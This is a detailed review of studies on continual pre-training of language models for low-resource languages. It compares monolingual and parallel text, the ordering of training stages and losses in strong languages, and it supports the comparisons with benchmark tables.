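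Parallel text did help the two weaker base models when they translated from English into languages that always came second. Viking's English-to-Zulu score rose from 0.94 to 12.55 with parallel text but only to 1.63 with monolingual text. Llama 2's English-to-Thai score rose from 3.60 to 21.99 with parallel text and to 16.84 with monolingual text. The paper's broad statement that parallel training did worse at every resource level describes translation into English.

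### Topic classification, code and related languages

SIB-200 is a cleaner comparison because language mixing can't affect it. The table gives Llama 3.1's accuracy in percent. The high-resource group includes English here.

| Group | Base model | Monolingual | Parallel | Monolingual and code | Parallel and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 76.63 | 64.21 | 71.41 | 68.47 | 72.39 |
| Medium | 65.85 | 52.53 | 64.05 | 62.83 | 65.77 |
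| Low | 56.86 | 52.04 | 62.91 | 61.77 | 64.54 |

Parallel text outperformed monolingual text by 7 to 12 points in every group. Only the low-resource languages improved on the base model, by 6.1 points, and they improved with every mix except plain monolingual text. Leaving out Wolof, whose amounts of text don't match, changes the results little (64.2% with parallel text and 53.0% without).

The gap between the high and low groups shrank in both runs without code. Parallel training cut it from 19.8 points to 8.5, with a little over half of the reduction coming from gains in the low group and the rest from losses in the high group. Monolingual training cut it to 12.2 points because both groups lost accuracy and the high group lost more.

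Accuracy on the low-resource languages rose in both conditions for the other two base models. Llama 2 went from 17.40% to 20.84% with parallel text and 24.51% with monolingual text, though the paper's prose describes the parallel-text result as a significant decline. Viking went from 17.57% to 29.25% with parallel text and 21.33% with monolingual text. A model that always answered "science/technology" would score 25%, so neither model clearly learned to classify the sentences, and only the Llama 3.1 results provide much evidence.

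Even those need some caution, because Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 but the reverse with Llama 3.

Adding code to monolingual training raised Llama 3.1's accuracy in low-resource languages by almost ten points, nearly as much as replacing the monolingual text with parallel text did. The code was added to the other text and made up a third of each mix, so these runs were about 50% longer. Li and colleagues think that code helps the model learn structure. It may also have worked as replay, since code was part of Llama's original training and contains a good deal of English. Adding code to monolingual training lowered Llama 3.1's scores for translation into English by less than one point in each language group, and raised the scores of Llama 2 and Viking in the high-resource languages.

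The team also tested 25 languages that it had left out of training but considered related to the training languages. Llama 3.1's average performance on these languages fell in all 12 of its runs. The largest relative drop was 44%, after monolingual training on Thai, Yoruba, Shona and Wolof. Accuracy in Hausa fell from 67% to 32% in that run, and it fell almost as much with parallel training. Some of these relationships are distant. Hausa and Yoruba, for example, belong to different language families.

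Zulu's close relatives did better. After parallel training on a group that included Zulu, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.4% in Xhosa and from 47.6% to 58.8% in Swati, while monolingual training lowered both. The Xhosa gain is less than one standard error for a single language, so only the Swati gain is real evidence of transfer. The earlier study's three labels also did not predict the results, since "stagnant" languages such as Shona and Wolof improved a good deal with parallel text.

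### Why the two studies disagree

Neither study varied the things that most obviously separate them, so the explanations below are inferences.

Li's 100 million words per group are probably 200 to 300 million tokens, so a run of two passes comes to less than a fiftieth of the 34.7 billion tokens that Nguyen and colleagues used for their larger model. Li's pairs contained 3.1 million words of Kyrgyz, while Lao, the smallest language in the other collection, had 400 million tokens. Iyer's joined pairs began to help only at about 300 million tokens, roughly the size of one of Li's runs. A model can probably learn the layout of the pairs from far less text than it needs to learn a language. If so, a short run would teach it to produce one language after another before it had learned much Kyrgyz.

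Replay may matter as well. A quarter of Nguyen's text was ordinary English documents, which keep a model used to staying in one language. Li's parallel runs without code contained only pairs, while between a quarter and a half of the words in the monolingual runs were English web text, which may have protected those models' English. The runs with code are a partial test of replay. Adding code to the parallel text raised the score for translation from Chinese and German into English only from 7.47 to 11.1, so replaying code does not stop the running on.

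The most direct candidate explanation is the end-of-text marker, which follows every pair in Nguyen's training text but does not appear in Li's published layout. No source compares the same model trained on the same pairs with and without the marker. The nearest evidence is in *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024), which describes small translation models trained on samples separated by an end marker. Their translations were at first far worse than expected because the test inputs lacked a marker before the source sentence, which the models had learned to treat as the signal that a new translation was starting. Models of this kind therefore depend heavily on such markers, but the experiment concerned the beginning of a translation, not its end.

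A marker might not be enough if every language keeps a fixed place in the pairs. A model that has always seen Cebuano followed by its translation may keep adding a translation after Cebuano text, regardless of what follows the second half of each pair. Randomising the order, as Nguyen's team did, removes that cue. Li's team have released their models, so anyone could check for this problem without new training by cutting each output at the first new language label and scoring it again. If this recovered most of the missing BLEU points, the models had learned to translate but not to stop after the translation.

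### Other mixes, other languages

Cui and colleagues compared five ratios of monolingual to parallel text, from all monolingual to all parallel, on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. They aimed for 2 billion tokens in each of 28 languages and mixed the two kinds of text at random. They put the two sentences of each parallel pair on separate lines, in random order and without language labels. After continual pre-training, they fine-tuned every model on about 196,000 translation examples, which would also teach a model when to stop generating.

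Any amount of parallel text improved translation overall. In the 18 languages that Cui's team class as high-resource, scores kept rising as the share of parallel text grew, but in the ten low-resource languages they did not. Monolingual text alone made translation from the high-resource languages into English worse. Cui's team infer that the model already writes the high-resource languages well and needs parallel text mainly to link them, while it needs more text of any kind in the low-resource languages before it can write them. The comparison was not quite equal for the low-resource languages, where it matters most, because some had too little text to fill their 2 billion tokens.

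They therefore use all the parallel text available for each language and fill the rest of the budget with monolingual text. They call this "parallel-first", meaning that parallel text gets priority, not that it comes first in training. This mix beat the fixed ratios except for translation from high-resource languages into English. After fine-tuning, the resulting model scored 39.72 spBLEU from English and 45.07 into English. Gemma 2 9B, with five examples in the prompt and no further training, had scored 33.05 and 42.00.

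The token table in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) lists about 1 billion parallel tokens and 100 million monolingual tokens for most languages. Khmer has only 72 million parallel tokens, so monolingual text makes up the remaining 1.03 billion. Equal total budgets can therefore still leave the weakest languages with little parallel text.

*AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from parallel text for African languages. The study continued training two Gemma 3 models on about 23 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages, and then tested several additions. One was 456 million tokens of parallel text, the best 4 million pairs from a mined collection of a billion. Another was 324 million tokens of English web pages and mathematics that GPT-4.1 had translated, mostly into African languages. The table gives SSA-COMET scores for translation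 quality (a learned metric designed for African languages) and accuracy on school mathematics.

| Training text | 4B, translation | 4B, mathematics | 12B, translation | 12B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.99 | 9.25 | 52.53 | 24.10 |
| Monolingual | 62.72 | 10.68 | 65.78 | 23.78 |
| Plus code and mathematics | 62.30 | 14.68 | not reported | not reported |
| Plus code, mathematics and parallel text | 63.21 | 14.29 | 65.86 | 27.82 |
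| Plus code, mathematics and machine translations | 63.17 | 14.81 | 66.23 | 30.87 |
| All of these | 63.34 | 13.35 | 65.83 | 29.61 |

Nearly all of the translation gain came from monolingual text. Adding parallel text to the smaller model's mix of monolingual text, code and mathematics raised translation by 0.9 points. Including it in the larger model's full mix lowered translation by 0.4 points and mathematics by 1.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that noise in mined pairs harms larger models more, but the differences are too small to support that firmly. Parallel text also made up less than 2% of the mix, so the experiment gives little evidence of what several billion tokens of it would do.

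Their models also show none of the losses in untrained languages that Li found, but little transfer to those languages either. In a separate run with a Qwen 3.5 model, the average score over five African languages outside the training text, including Ewe, Twi and Wolof, was 32.3 before training and 32.0 after. When the team added 30 more languages to the training text, including these five, the average rose to 48.6.

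## Parallel text in training from scratch, and the order of stages

Yu and colleagues gained almost nothing by adding parallel text to Gemma 3, but its original training data already included some. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the developers used both monolingual and parallel data to improve language coverage. The report gives neither the amounts nor the languages, so Yu's team could not know how much parallel text the model had already trained on. Accidental translations in the training data of other base models cause the same problem.

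Training from scratch removes much of this uncertainty, because the researchers choose every document and can take translations out. But it takes a lot of compute, so experiments of this kind use small models. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models of 1.35 billion parameters, each of which took about 6,000 GPU hours.

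### What accidental translations contribute

For each of three language pairs, Shao and colleagues combined 60 billion tokens of English web text with 60 billion of French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the documents contained two languages. Of these, 14% were translations, such as theses with abstracts in two languages, and 72% mixed languages without translating. The rest contained two languages by accident, such as an English article that ended with a French notice about Flash Player. The researchers trained one model on all the documents, one without any bilingual documents, and two with only one kind of bilingual document put back. The scores are BLEU with five examples in the prompt, averaged over the six translation directions.

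| Training text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 10.3 |
| Only the translations put back | 21.2 |
| Only the mixed-language documents put back | 13.8 |

(These are the averages of the published scores for each direction. The paper's own averages for the last three rows are 9.8, 20.2 and 12.4.)

Translations making up roughly 0.3% of the documents thus accounted for most of the difference. When translating a sample of texts into German, the English-German model trained without bilingual documents wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. When it failed to write German, it mostly repeated the English. Removing bilingual documents hardly changed scores on reasoning and comprehension tests, so without translations these models still learned to transfer knowledge between languages, but not to translate well.

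Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four English-Finnish models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with joined sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. The main measure of how closely the models' representations of English and Finnish sentences correspond peaked at about 0.7 in all four. The pairs slightly reduced the number of neurons that respond mainly to one language, and they may have sped up the alignment of the two languages early in training.

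A model can learn some translation without added parallel text. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and left the accidental translations in the training data. The model at first copied words from the prompt, and began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations only after about 11 billion tokens. By the end of training it translated 32% of the test words correctly.

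All these experiments used languages with plenty of web text. A base model has probably seen far fewer incidental translations in a language like Wolof, so deliberately adding translation pairs might matter more there.

### Sentence pairs at the start, throughout or at the end

Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, tested when a model should see its parallel text. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on about 167 billion tokens of mostly English text, of which 0.19% was Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese. They then replaced about 4.5 billion of those tokens, under 3% of the total, with English-Indonesian and English-Chinese sentence pairs. The table shows BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt.

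| Added text and its place | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Indonesian and Chinese sentences without the English, spread evenly | 2.49 | 9.75 | 1.73 | 4.25 |
| Both sides, but next to unrelated sentences, spread evenly | 3.31 | 13.90 | 3.76 | 2.69 |
| Pairs at the start | 25.41 | 21.02 | 18.61 | 7.09 |
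| Pairs spread evenly | 31.80 | 33.66 | 23.21 | 12.51 |
| Pairs at the end | 41.51 | 39.08 | 32.61 | 15.20 |

The third and fifth rows contain the same sentences, so the large difference between them comes from placing each sentence next to its translation. Putting the pairs at the end added a further 3 to 10 points.

The translation scores for the model trained on pairs first overstate how well it translated by the end of training. The team reports the saved version of each model that translated best on separate development data, and this model lost the ability to translate once the pairs ran out. Its best version must therefore date from early in the run. It probably averaged only 36.5% on English reasoning tests, compared with 50.4% for the model without pairs, because it had barely begun to train on ordinary text.

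Pairs also helped somewhat outside translation. On the Indonesian versions of XCOPA and XStoryCloze, the model without added text averaged 49.9%, about chance. Adding Indonesian sentences alone raised this to 51.5%, pairs spread evenly through training to 54.0%, and pairs at the end to 56.1%. In Chinese, pairs spread evenly did no better than Chinese sentences alone, but pairs at the end did better. English reasoning scores fell by 1.4 points when the pairs came last.

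Training on pairs in a single direction produced a model that translated well only in that direction. A model whose final stage contained only English-to-Indonesian pairs scored 44.32 in that direction and 0.14 in reverse, where it did worse than the model trained without any pairs. Kondo and colleagues found a milder form of the same imbalance in CPT.

Qorib and colleagues also removed poor translations, which cut the collection from 88 million pairs to about 41 million. Scores with examples in the prompt fell by 0.3 to 1.4 points, while English-to-Chinese translation without examples improved from 9.62 to 24.20. They ran each experiment once, so a change of one point could be luck, but the largest differences in the table are too big for that.

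### Whole documents, joined or apart

Huang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on parallel text from start to finish. Their corpus consists of English web documents and machine translations of them into French or Swahili, with about 150 billion tokens per language. Joined training places each document next to its translation and alternates which language comes first. Separate training uses the same documents but samples each one independently. Both kinds of run started from the same initial parameters and lasted 200 billion tokens.

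The team also took English-French models after 60, 100 and 160 billion tokens of training and continued each for 20 billion tokens with the other method. In the next table, "Understanding" is the average percentage of correct answers on six tests in English and French. BLEU is averaged over two test sets, both translation directions and two prompts.

| Measure and total tokens | Separate | Joined | Joined, then separate | Separate, then joined |
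|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, 80 billion | 45.88 | 45.77 | 46.79 | 46.86 |
| Understanding, 120 billion | 47.74 | 46.18 | 47.79 | 47.59 |
| Understanding, 180 billion | 47.24 | 47.64 | 47.64 | 48.26 |
| BLEU, 80 billion | 17.79 | 0.24 | 29.46 | 20.18 |
| BLEU, 120 billion | 19.25 | 14.23 | 34.03 | 22.34 |
| BLEU, 180 billion | 22.29 | 20.68 | 35.77 | 33.32 |

Joined training alone did not reliably improve understanding. Across the whole run, its average stayed within 1.64 points of separate training, sometimes above and sometimes below. Joined training followed by separate training for the last 20 billion tokens scored 12 to 15 BLEU points higher than separate training throughout, but improved understanding by only 0.05 to 0.9 points.

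Part of these gains may come from the learning-rate schedule rather than the switch. The unswitched models kept a constant learning rate to the end, while the switched models got a new schedule in which the rate rose briefly and then fell to a fiftieth of its peak. Models often improve when the learning rate falls near the end of training. A fair control would have continued separate training on the new schedule, but the team did not run one. The comparison between the two orders doesn't have this problem, because both used the same schedule.

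Most of the difference in translation scores between the two orders comes from the choice of prompt, at least for English and French. One prompt labels the languages "English:" and "French:", as the joined training documents do. The other uses "English phrase:" and "French phrase:". The published BLEU scores, averaged for each prompt, are as follows.

| Total tokens | Joined, then separate, "French:" | Joined, then separate, "French phrase:" | Separate, then joined, "French:" | Separate, then joined, "French phrase:" |
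|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 31.4 | 27.5 | 12.3 | 28.0 |
| 120 billion | 34.2 | 33.8 | 9.5 | 35.1 |
| 180 billion | 36.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 37.2 |

With the "phrase" labels, the reverse order is slightly better at every budget. The training layout is a likely cause. In joined training, a line break follows the label "French:", and the test program cuts off the output at the first line break, so a model that reproduced this layout would have its answer cut off before the first word. At 80 billion tokens, the joined model scored exactly 0.00 in six of the eight test conditions, which fits this explanation and suggests empty outputs. Confirming it would require checking the outputs.

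### The Swahili result

For English and Swahili, the team switched methods only at 100 billion tokens. It calls this the low-resource setting but gives no cut-off. The table shows the results at 120 billion tokens, with understanding scores averaged over four tests per language.

| Training | English understanding | Swahili understanding | BLEU into Swahili | BLEU into English | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
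| Separate | 53.08 | 45.69 | 15.5 | 2.7 | 9.07 |
| Joined | 51.12 | 45.02 | 18.2 | 6.3 | 12.28 |
| Joined, then separate | 52.51 | 47.72 | 23.7 | 2.6 | 13.18 |
| Separate, then joined | 54.24 | 45.98 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.54 |

Joined training followed by separate training gave the best Swahili scores. It beat separate training alone by 2.0 points in understanding and 4.1 in BLEU. English understanding was 0.6 points lower than with separate training alone, so the gap between the two languages narrowed mostly because Swahili improved.

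The measured Swahili gain in understanding amounts to a small number of extra correct answers. The largest part came from XCOPA, where the score rose from 58.8% to 62.4%, or 18 more correct answers out of 500. Another part came from a four-choice exam, where the score rose from 25.75% with separate training, about what guessing gives, to 28% with staged training. The standard error of a four-test average is about 0.9 points, and the team trained each version once.

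Translation improved only into Swahili. No model translated Swahili into English well, although all had trained on tens of billions of English tokens and should have been able to write English. The model trained in the reverse order failed in both directions and with both prompts, so the labels alone probably can't explain its score of 1.54 BLEU. The experiment doesn't show whether that model had lost the ability to translate or had stopped responding to the prompts.

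### Measuring what a matching passage is worth

To find out why joined training helped translation more than understanding, Huang and colleagues measured how well a model uses a translation placed in front of it. They took 173 news articles that exist in English and French. The model had to predict the second and third sentences of the French version after three kinds of context:

- the first French sentence alone
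- the first three English sentences of the same article, then the first French sentence
- three English sentences from an unrelated article, then the first French sentence

They then repeated the test with English as the language to predict. If L is the loss in bits per byte of predicted text, the value of the matching passage is

benefit = L(after the unrelated passage) − L(after the matching passage)

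Any long stretch of English before a French sentence changes the prediction, so subtracting from the result for an unrelated passage isolates the help that comes from the matching content. The table gives this benefit at 120 billion tokens.

| Training | Predicting French | Predicting English |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.345 | 0.346 |
| Joined | 0.458 | 0.488 |
| Joined, then separate | 0.443 | 0.426 |
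| Separate, then joined | 0.442 | 0.459 |

The matching English reduces the loss on 200 bytes of French by about 92 bits for the joined model and about 69 for the separate model. The separate model had learned to use translations without training on documents joined to their translations, but it used them less well. When the team blocked the models' middle layers from attending to the matching English sentences, the loss per French token rose by 0.62 to 0.73 in the models with some joined training and by 0.40 in the separate one. The joined models therefore relied more on the translation itself. Health documents in English and Swahili gave a similar result.

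When given only the first French sentence, the joined model predicted the rest less accurately than the separate model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and testing. In joined training, the model usually has the translation in its context when it predicts the second document of a pair, so it gets less practice at predicting from one language alone. Most tests of understanding are in one language and provide no translation.

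A test of general knowledge in English, in which the model had to judge which of two things a property belongs to, supports this account. At 120 billion tokens, the joined model got 68.0% right and the separate model got 75.5%. With 20 billion tokens of separate training at the end, the joined model reached 75.2%.

Some of the improvement may again come from the learning rate. Single-language prediction improved during the last stage in both orders, even when that stage consisted of joined documents, where the mismatch alone should have made it worse. The improvement was about twice as large when the last stage consisted of separate documents, so the mismatch probably explains part of it.

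### Which order, and why the advice differs

Qorib and colleagues recommend putting parallel text at the end of training, while Huang and colleagues recommend starting with joined text and ending with separate text. The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain this disagreement.

The most important difference is probably what the other stage contains. In Qorib's runs, the pairs at the start were followed by more than 160 billion tokens of text with almost no Indonesian or Chinese, so the model could easily forget both languages. In Huang's runs, the separate stage contained the same two languages in the same corpus and lasted only 20 billion tokens, so the model kept training on French or Swahili after the joined documents stopped.

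The share of parallel text also differs greatly. Qorib's pairs made up under 3% of training but supplied most of the Indonesian and Chinese that the model saw. All of Huang's text came in two languages, and only its arrangement varied. When parallel text is scarce, as in Qorib's case, putting it last protects it. Huang had plenty, so the last stage could be used to improve what joined training does badly.

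Qorib's pairs are single sentences in nearly the same layout as the translation test, so ending training with them gives the model direct practice at translating a sentence on request. Huang's pairs are whole documents joined together, and ending with them trains the model to continue with a long text. This may partly explain why Huang's reverse order did so badly with the "French:" prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Just Go Parallel*, likewise found that placing pairs last in CPT worked better than placing them first. They note that the developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model with up to 70 billion parameters, also put parallel data in the last of its five pre-training stages but did not measure what it contributed.

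### A staged recipe for Slovene

Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026), a team in Ljubljana, chose the opposite order for GaMS3-12B, a model that people use. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* describes how they built it from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in three stages of CPT.

| Stage | Tokens | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel alignment | 12.8 billion | English and Slovene, 90% of it English Wikipedia with the team's own machine translation |
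| Main CPT | 100.9 billion | About half Slovene, over a quarter English, the rest Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian |
| Long-context CPT | 20.1 billion | The best text in the same languages, in sequences of up to 131,000 tokens |

The parallel stage came first to ease the move from Gemma's mostly English training text to a mostly Slovene mix. The team arranged the parallel text in three ways: alternating the two languages paragraph by paragraph, joining whole documents, and leaving the two versions as separate documents. English text in the later stages served as replay.

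After instruction tuning, GaMS3 beat the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on six of ten Slovene benchmark scores and nearly tied with it on a seventh. For example, it answered 77.4% of easy science questions correctly, compared with 69.4% for Gemma 3. When translating from English, it wrote in the wrong language 1.1% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Gemma 3. It did worse on both scores of a truthfulness test and on school mathematics, where it scored 68.9% to Gemma 3's 74.3%.

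These results show that the whole recipe works for Slovene, but they provide little evidence about the order of the stages. The team did not compare GaMS3 with a version trained on the parallel text last or not at all, and the two instruction-tuned models also differ in their tuning data.

### What carries over to continual pre-training

Qorib's run with parallel text at the end resembles small-scale continual pre-training. The model trained on 162 billion tokens of mostly English text and then on 4 billion tokens of parallel text, and it gained nearly all its ability to translate in that last stage. This result supports using limited parallel text late in training when the base model knows little of the new languages.

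Huang's result suggests following the parallel text with a short stage of monolingual text in the same languages, particularly if the model must do more than translate. No one has tested exactly this in continual pre-training. In the nearest experiment, Nguyen's order comparison, monolingual text after parallel text made translation worse. But that monolingual stage made up half of the new text, compared with a sixth of Huang's 120-billion-token run, and it lasted only a few billion tokens in a 1-billion-parameter model. It would be useful to train a 7-billion-parameter base model mostly on parallel text and finish with different amounts of monolingual text, keeping the learning-rate schedule the same.

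How model size changes these results is also an open question. Kale and colleagues found that a larger model gained less from parallel text than a smaller one, so an order of training stages that helps a model with 1.3 billion parameters may matter less for one with 8 or 70 billion.

Swahili is also better resourced than a typical low-resource language, and it counts as high-resource under the rule in *No Language Left Behind*. Huang's team could train on tens of billions of tokens of Swahili only because machine translation into Swahili is good enough to produce them. Li and colleagues had about half a million words of monolingual Wolof, and no team has compared different orders of training stages at that scale.

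## Whether weak languages gain or strong languages lose

Continual pre-training (CPT) often narrows the gap between weak languages and English, but on some tests most of the narrowing is English getting worse. Belebele, the reading test with four answers to choose from, is the clearest case. Llama 3 8B scores 74.56% on it in English and 29.22% in Northern Sotho, one of South Africa's official languages. After Ji and colleagues continued its training on their bilingual mix, it scored 56.78% and 35.22%. The gap G fell from 45.34 points to 21.56, and the formula for the narrowing splits the fall into two parts:

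45.34 − 21.56 = (35.22 − 29.22) + (74.56 − 56.78) = 6.00 + 17.78

About three quarters of the fall in the gap comes from lower English accuracy. The model correctly answers 54 more of the 900 questions in Northern Sotho and 160 fewer in English.

### The same sum for other languages and tests

The next table repeats the calculation for the other languages whose Belebele scores the paper prints, with both training mixes.

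| Languages | Mix | Gap before | Gap after | Weak language gained | Strong language lost | Share of narrowing due to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Northern Sotho | Bilingual | 45.34 | 21.56 | 6.00 | 17.78 | 75% |
| English and Northern Sotho | Monolingual | 45.34 | 19.00 | 7.78 | 18.56 | 70% |
| French and Mongolian | Bilingual | 25.78 | 10.34 | 4.22 | 11.22 | 73% |
| French and Mongolian | Monolingual | 25.78 | 12.67 | 3.33 | 9.78 | 75% |
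| Italian and Malagasy | Bilingual | 29.78 | 13.00 | 2.56 | 14.22 | 85% |
| Italian and Malagasy | Monolingual | 29.78 | 14.78 | 4.34 | 10.66 | 71% |

English performance fell slightly more with the monolingual mix than with the bilingual one, so the loss is not specific to parallel text. It also occurred in another team's model, the Llama 3 version of LLaMAX, which Lu and colleagues trained on about 100 languages. That model lost 12.2 points in English and gained 1.1 in Northern Sotho.

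Guessing gives 25% on Belebele, which makes the weak languages' scores look better than they are. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score s, in percent, is then 100k + 25(1 − k), which gives

k = (s − 25) / 75

By this estimate, Llama 3 answered 66% of the English questions correctly without guessing before the bilingual training and 42% after it. In Northern Sotho, the share rose from 6% to 14%. Before the training, accuracy in Northern Sotho could fall by only 4 points before reaching chance, while accuracy in English could fall by 50, so training that damaged every language equally would still narrow the gap.

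Sampling error matters more for the gains than for the losses. With 900 questions, the standard error of a change in one language is about 2.2 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The English loss is eight times that and the Northern Sotho gain is nearly three times that, but the Malagasy gain with the bilingual mix is small enough to be due to chance.

Ji and colleagues chose these six languages as examples, and they are not a representative sample. The paper describes Mongolian as low-resource here, but its tier list puts Mongolian in the top tier with French. The average over all 122 languages fell from 40.73% to 39.84%, a total loss of about 109 percentage points summed across the languages. English, French and Italian account for 43 of those points, while the three weak languages gained 13. The other 116 languages therefore lost about 0.7 points each on average, so any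 gains in reading comprehension among them were too small to offset the losses.

The result was worse with Llama 3.1. After the bilingual training, its average fell from 52.50% to 40.59% in the high-resource group and from 45.34% to 37.25% in the low-resource group. The gap narrowed from 7.2 points to 3.3 because the high-resource group lost more. These groups are loose mixtures of languages, but since the average fell in every group, regrouping the languages would not produce an overall gain.

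The results differ on XStoryCloze, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a story, and differ again on MGSM, a mathematics test. In the next table, "weak" refers to the base model's starting score, since Ji and colleagues place both Burmese and Swahili in their medium-high tier.

| Test and languages | Mix | Gap before | Gap after | Weak language gained | English lost | Share of narrowing due to loss |
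|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, English and Burmese | Bilingual | 27.60 | 12.78 | 11.91 | 2.91 | 20% |
| Stories, English and Burmese | Monolingual | 27.60 | 15.48 | 9.60 | 2.52 | 21% |
| Mathematics, English and Swahili | Bilingual | 26.80 | 5.60 | 6.00 | 15.20 | 72% |
| Mathematics, English and Swahili | Monolingual | 26.80 | 2.80 | 9.20 | 14.80 | 62% |

On the story test, four fifths of the narrowing comes from improvement in Burmese, where the base model did no better than chance. Spanish, Russian and Chinese also gained a little with the bilingual mix. This is the study's best evidence that CPT can help weak languages without much loss in strong ones, at least on a two-choice test.

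In mathematics, Llama 3 got worse in the languages in which it had been good. It had solved more than 36% of the problems in English, Spanish, German, Russian, Thai and French, and all six scores fell with both mixes. Its scores in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu started between 6% and 24%, and all three rose. The Thai score fell 14 points with the bilingual mix, nearly as much as the English score, although Ji and colleagues class Thai as only a medium-resource language. How much a language can lose seems to depend on how well the model already did in it, and the amount of text in the language is only a rough guide to that.

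### Translation into and out of ten languages

The gap between strong and weak languages can change without any language getting worse. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter English model in two separate runs, one on monolingual text and one on parallel text, both with replay. Parallel text gave better translations in all ten languages and in both directions. The table gives BLEU scores on Flores-200, with languages ordered by number of available sentence pairs, from 4.2 million for Lao to 71.3 million for Chinese.

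| Language | From English, monolingual | From English, parallel | Gain | Into English, monolingual | Into English, parallel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao | 14.61 | 16.47 | 1.86 | 30.67 | 34.94 | 4.27 |
| Khmer | 13.87 | 17.99 | 4.12 | 26.70 | 32.92 | 6.22 |
| Burmese | 5.28 | 9.25 | 3.97 | 10.86 | 22.44 | 11.58 |
| Thai | 20.62 | 28.66 | 8.04 | 27.84 | 35.07 | 7.23 |
| Tamil | 7.73 | 17.58 | 9.85 | 21.83 | 33.45 | 11.62 |
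| Vietnamese | 35.30 | 43.44 | 8.14 | 34.42 | 41.00 | 6.58 |
| Malay | 37.66 | 44.50 | 6.84 | 41.75 | 49.06 | 7.31 |
| Tagalog | 34.30 | 37.92 | 3.62 | 44.07 | 51.93 | 7.86 |
| Indonesian | 41.40 | 49.50 | 8.10 | 41.56 | 49.48 | 7.92 |
| Chinese | 30.90 | 45.86 | 14.96 | 21.76 | 30.06 | 8.30 |

The low-resource group here is Lao, Khmer and Burmese, which have 10 million pairs or fewer, and the high-resource group is Indonesian, Vietnamese and Chinese. When the models translate from English, parallel text adds an average of 3.3 points to the first group and 10.4 to the second, which widens the gap from 24.6 points after monolingual training to 31.7 after parallel training. When they translate into English, the two groups gain about equally (7.4 and 7.6 points), and the gap stays near 10 points.

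Parallel text can widen the gap between two languages in one direction of translation and narrow it in the other. The gap between Indonesian and Burmese is 4.1 points wider with parallel text when the models translate from English and 3.7 points narrower when they translate into English. Translation from English into Burmese improved too, so the wider gap was not a setback for Burmese readers.

The widening also depends on measuring gains in BLEU points, which are not directly comparable between Khmer and Chinese. Both groups gained 29% over their monolingual scores. They also gained similar amounts when translating into English, where scores are easier to compare.

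Averages over the ten languages also hid losses. In the smaller trial that led the team to use parallel text alone, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on pairs beat the one trained on an even mixture by 0.6 points on average into English. But it scored 6.13 for Lao, against 23.87 with the mixture, and 3.19 from English into Khmer, against 8.61. These scores come from single runs of very small models, and Lao recovered at 7 billion parameters. However, a team that cared mainly about Khmer and Lao would have picked the mixture, and Nguyen and colleagues did not train a model on the mixture at the larger size.

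When translating from English, Sailor 2 ties with the comparison model on average, but it leads by 4 to 6.5 points on translation into Lao, Khmer and Burmese and trails on translation into Indonesian, Chinese and Tamil.

English scores were not much lower after training on parallel text than after training on monolingual text. The model trained on parallel text scored 85.0% on the English version of XCOPA, and the model trained on monolingual text scored 86.0%. On English XNLI they scored 52.1% and 52.6%, and on English PAWS-X the model trained on parallel text scored 3.7 points higher.

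### Why the strong languages pay

Models catastrophically forget strong languages because the training loss doesn't reward keeping abilities that the new text doesn't use. Ji and colleagues included English, but English web text makes up only 0.10% of their bilingual mix and 0.15% of the monolingual one. Most of the remaining English is scientific papers, which have little in common with Belebele's passages. The monolingual mix has a larger share of papers, but this did not protect the English score. The kind of English may matter more than the amount, though no run tested this directly.

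The amount of pre-training the base model has had may matter as well. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, gave the same instruction tuning to versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pre-training. The base model kept improving as pre-training went on, but after tuning, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training did worse than the one with 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and 2% on science questions. It did about as well as a version with half as much pre-training. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

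To find out why, they trained much smaller models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters and between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and then damaged them in a controlled way. If θ is the list of a model's parameters, the damaged model is

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here γ sets the size of the random noise, and Σ is the covariance of the parameters' initial values. Springer and colleagues measured perplexity (e raised to the loss, so lower is better) on ordinary web text. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pre-training, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Early in pre-training, the base model improves faster than its fragility grows, so longer pre-training still gives a better model after noise or fine-tuning. Later, the growing fragility outweighs the improvement, and the final perplexity rises. With larger noise or a higher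 learning rate, this rise starts earlier in pre-training.

Ji and colleagues cite this finding to explain why Llama 3 and 3.1 lost more than Llama 2 did, particularly in high-resource languages. *SeaLLMs* (2023) also fits the pattern. It continued training Llama 2 13B on Southeast Asian languages and reported that the model kept or improved its English.

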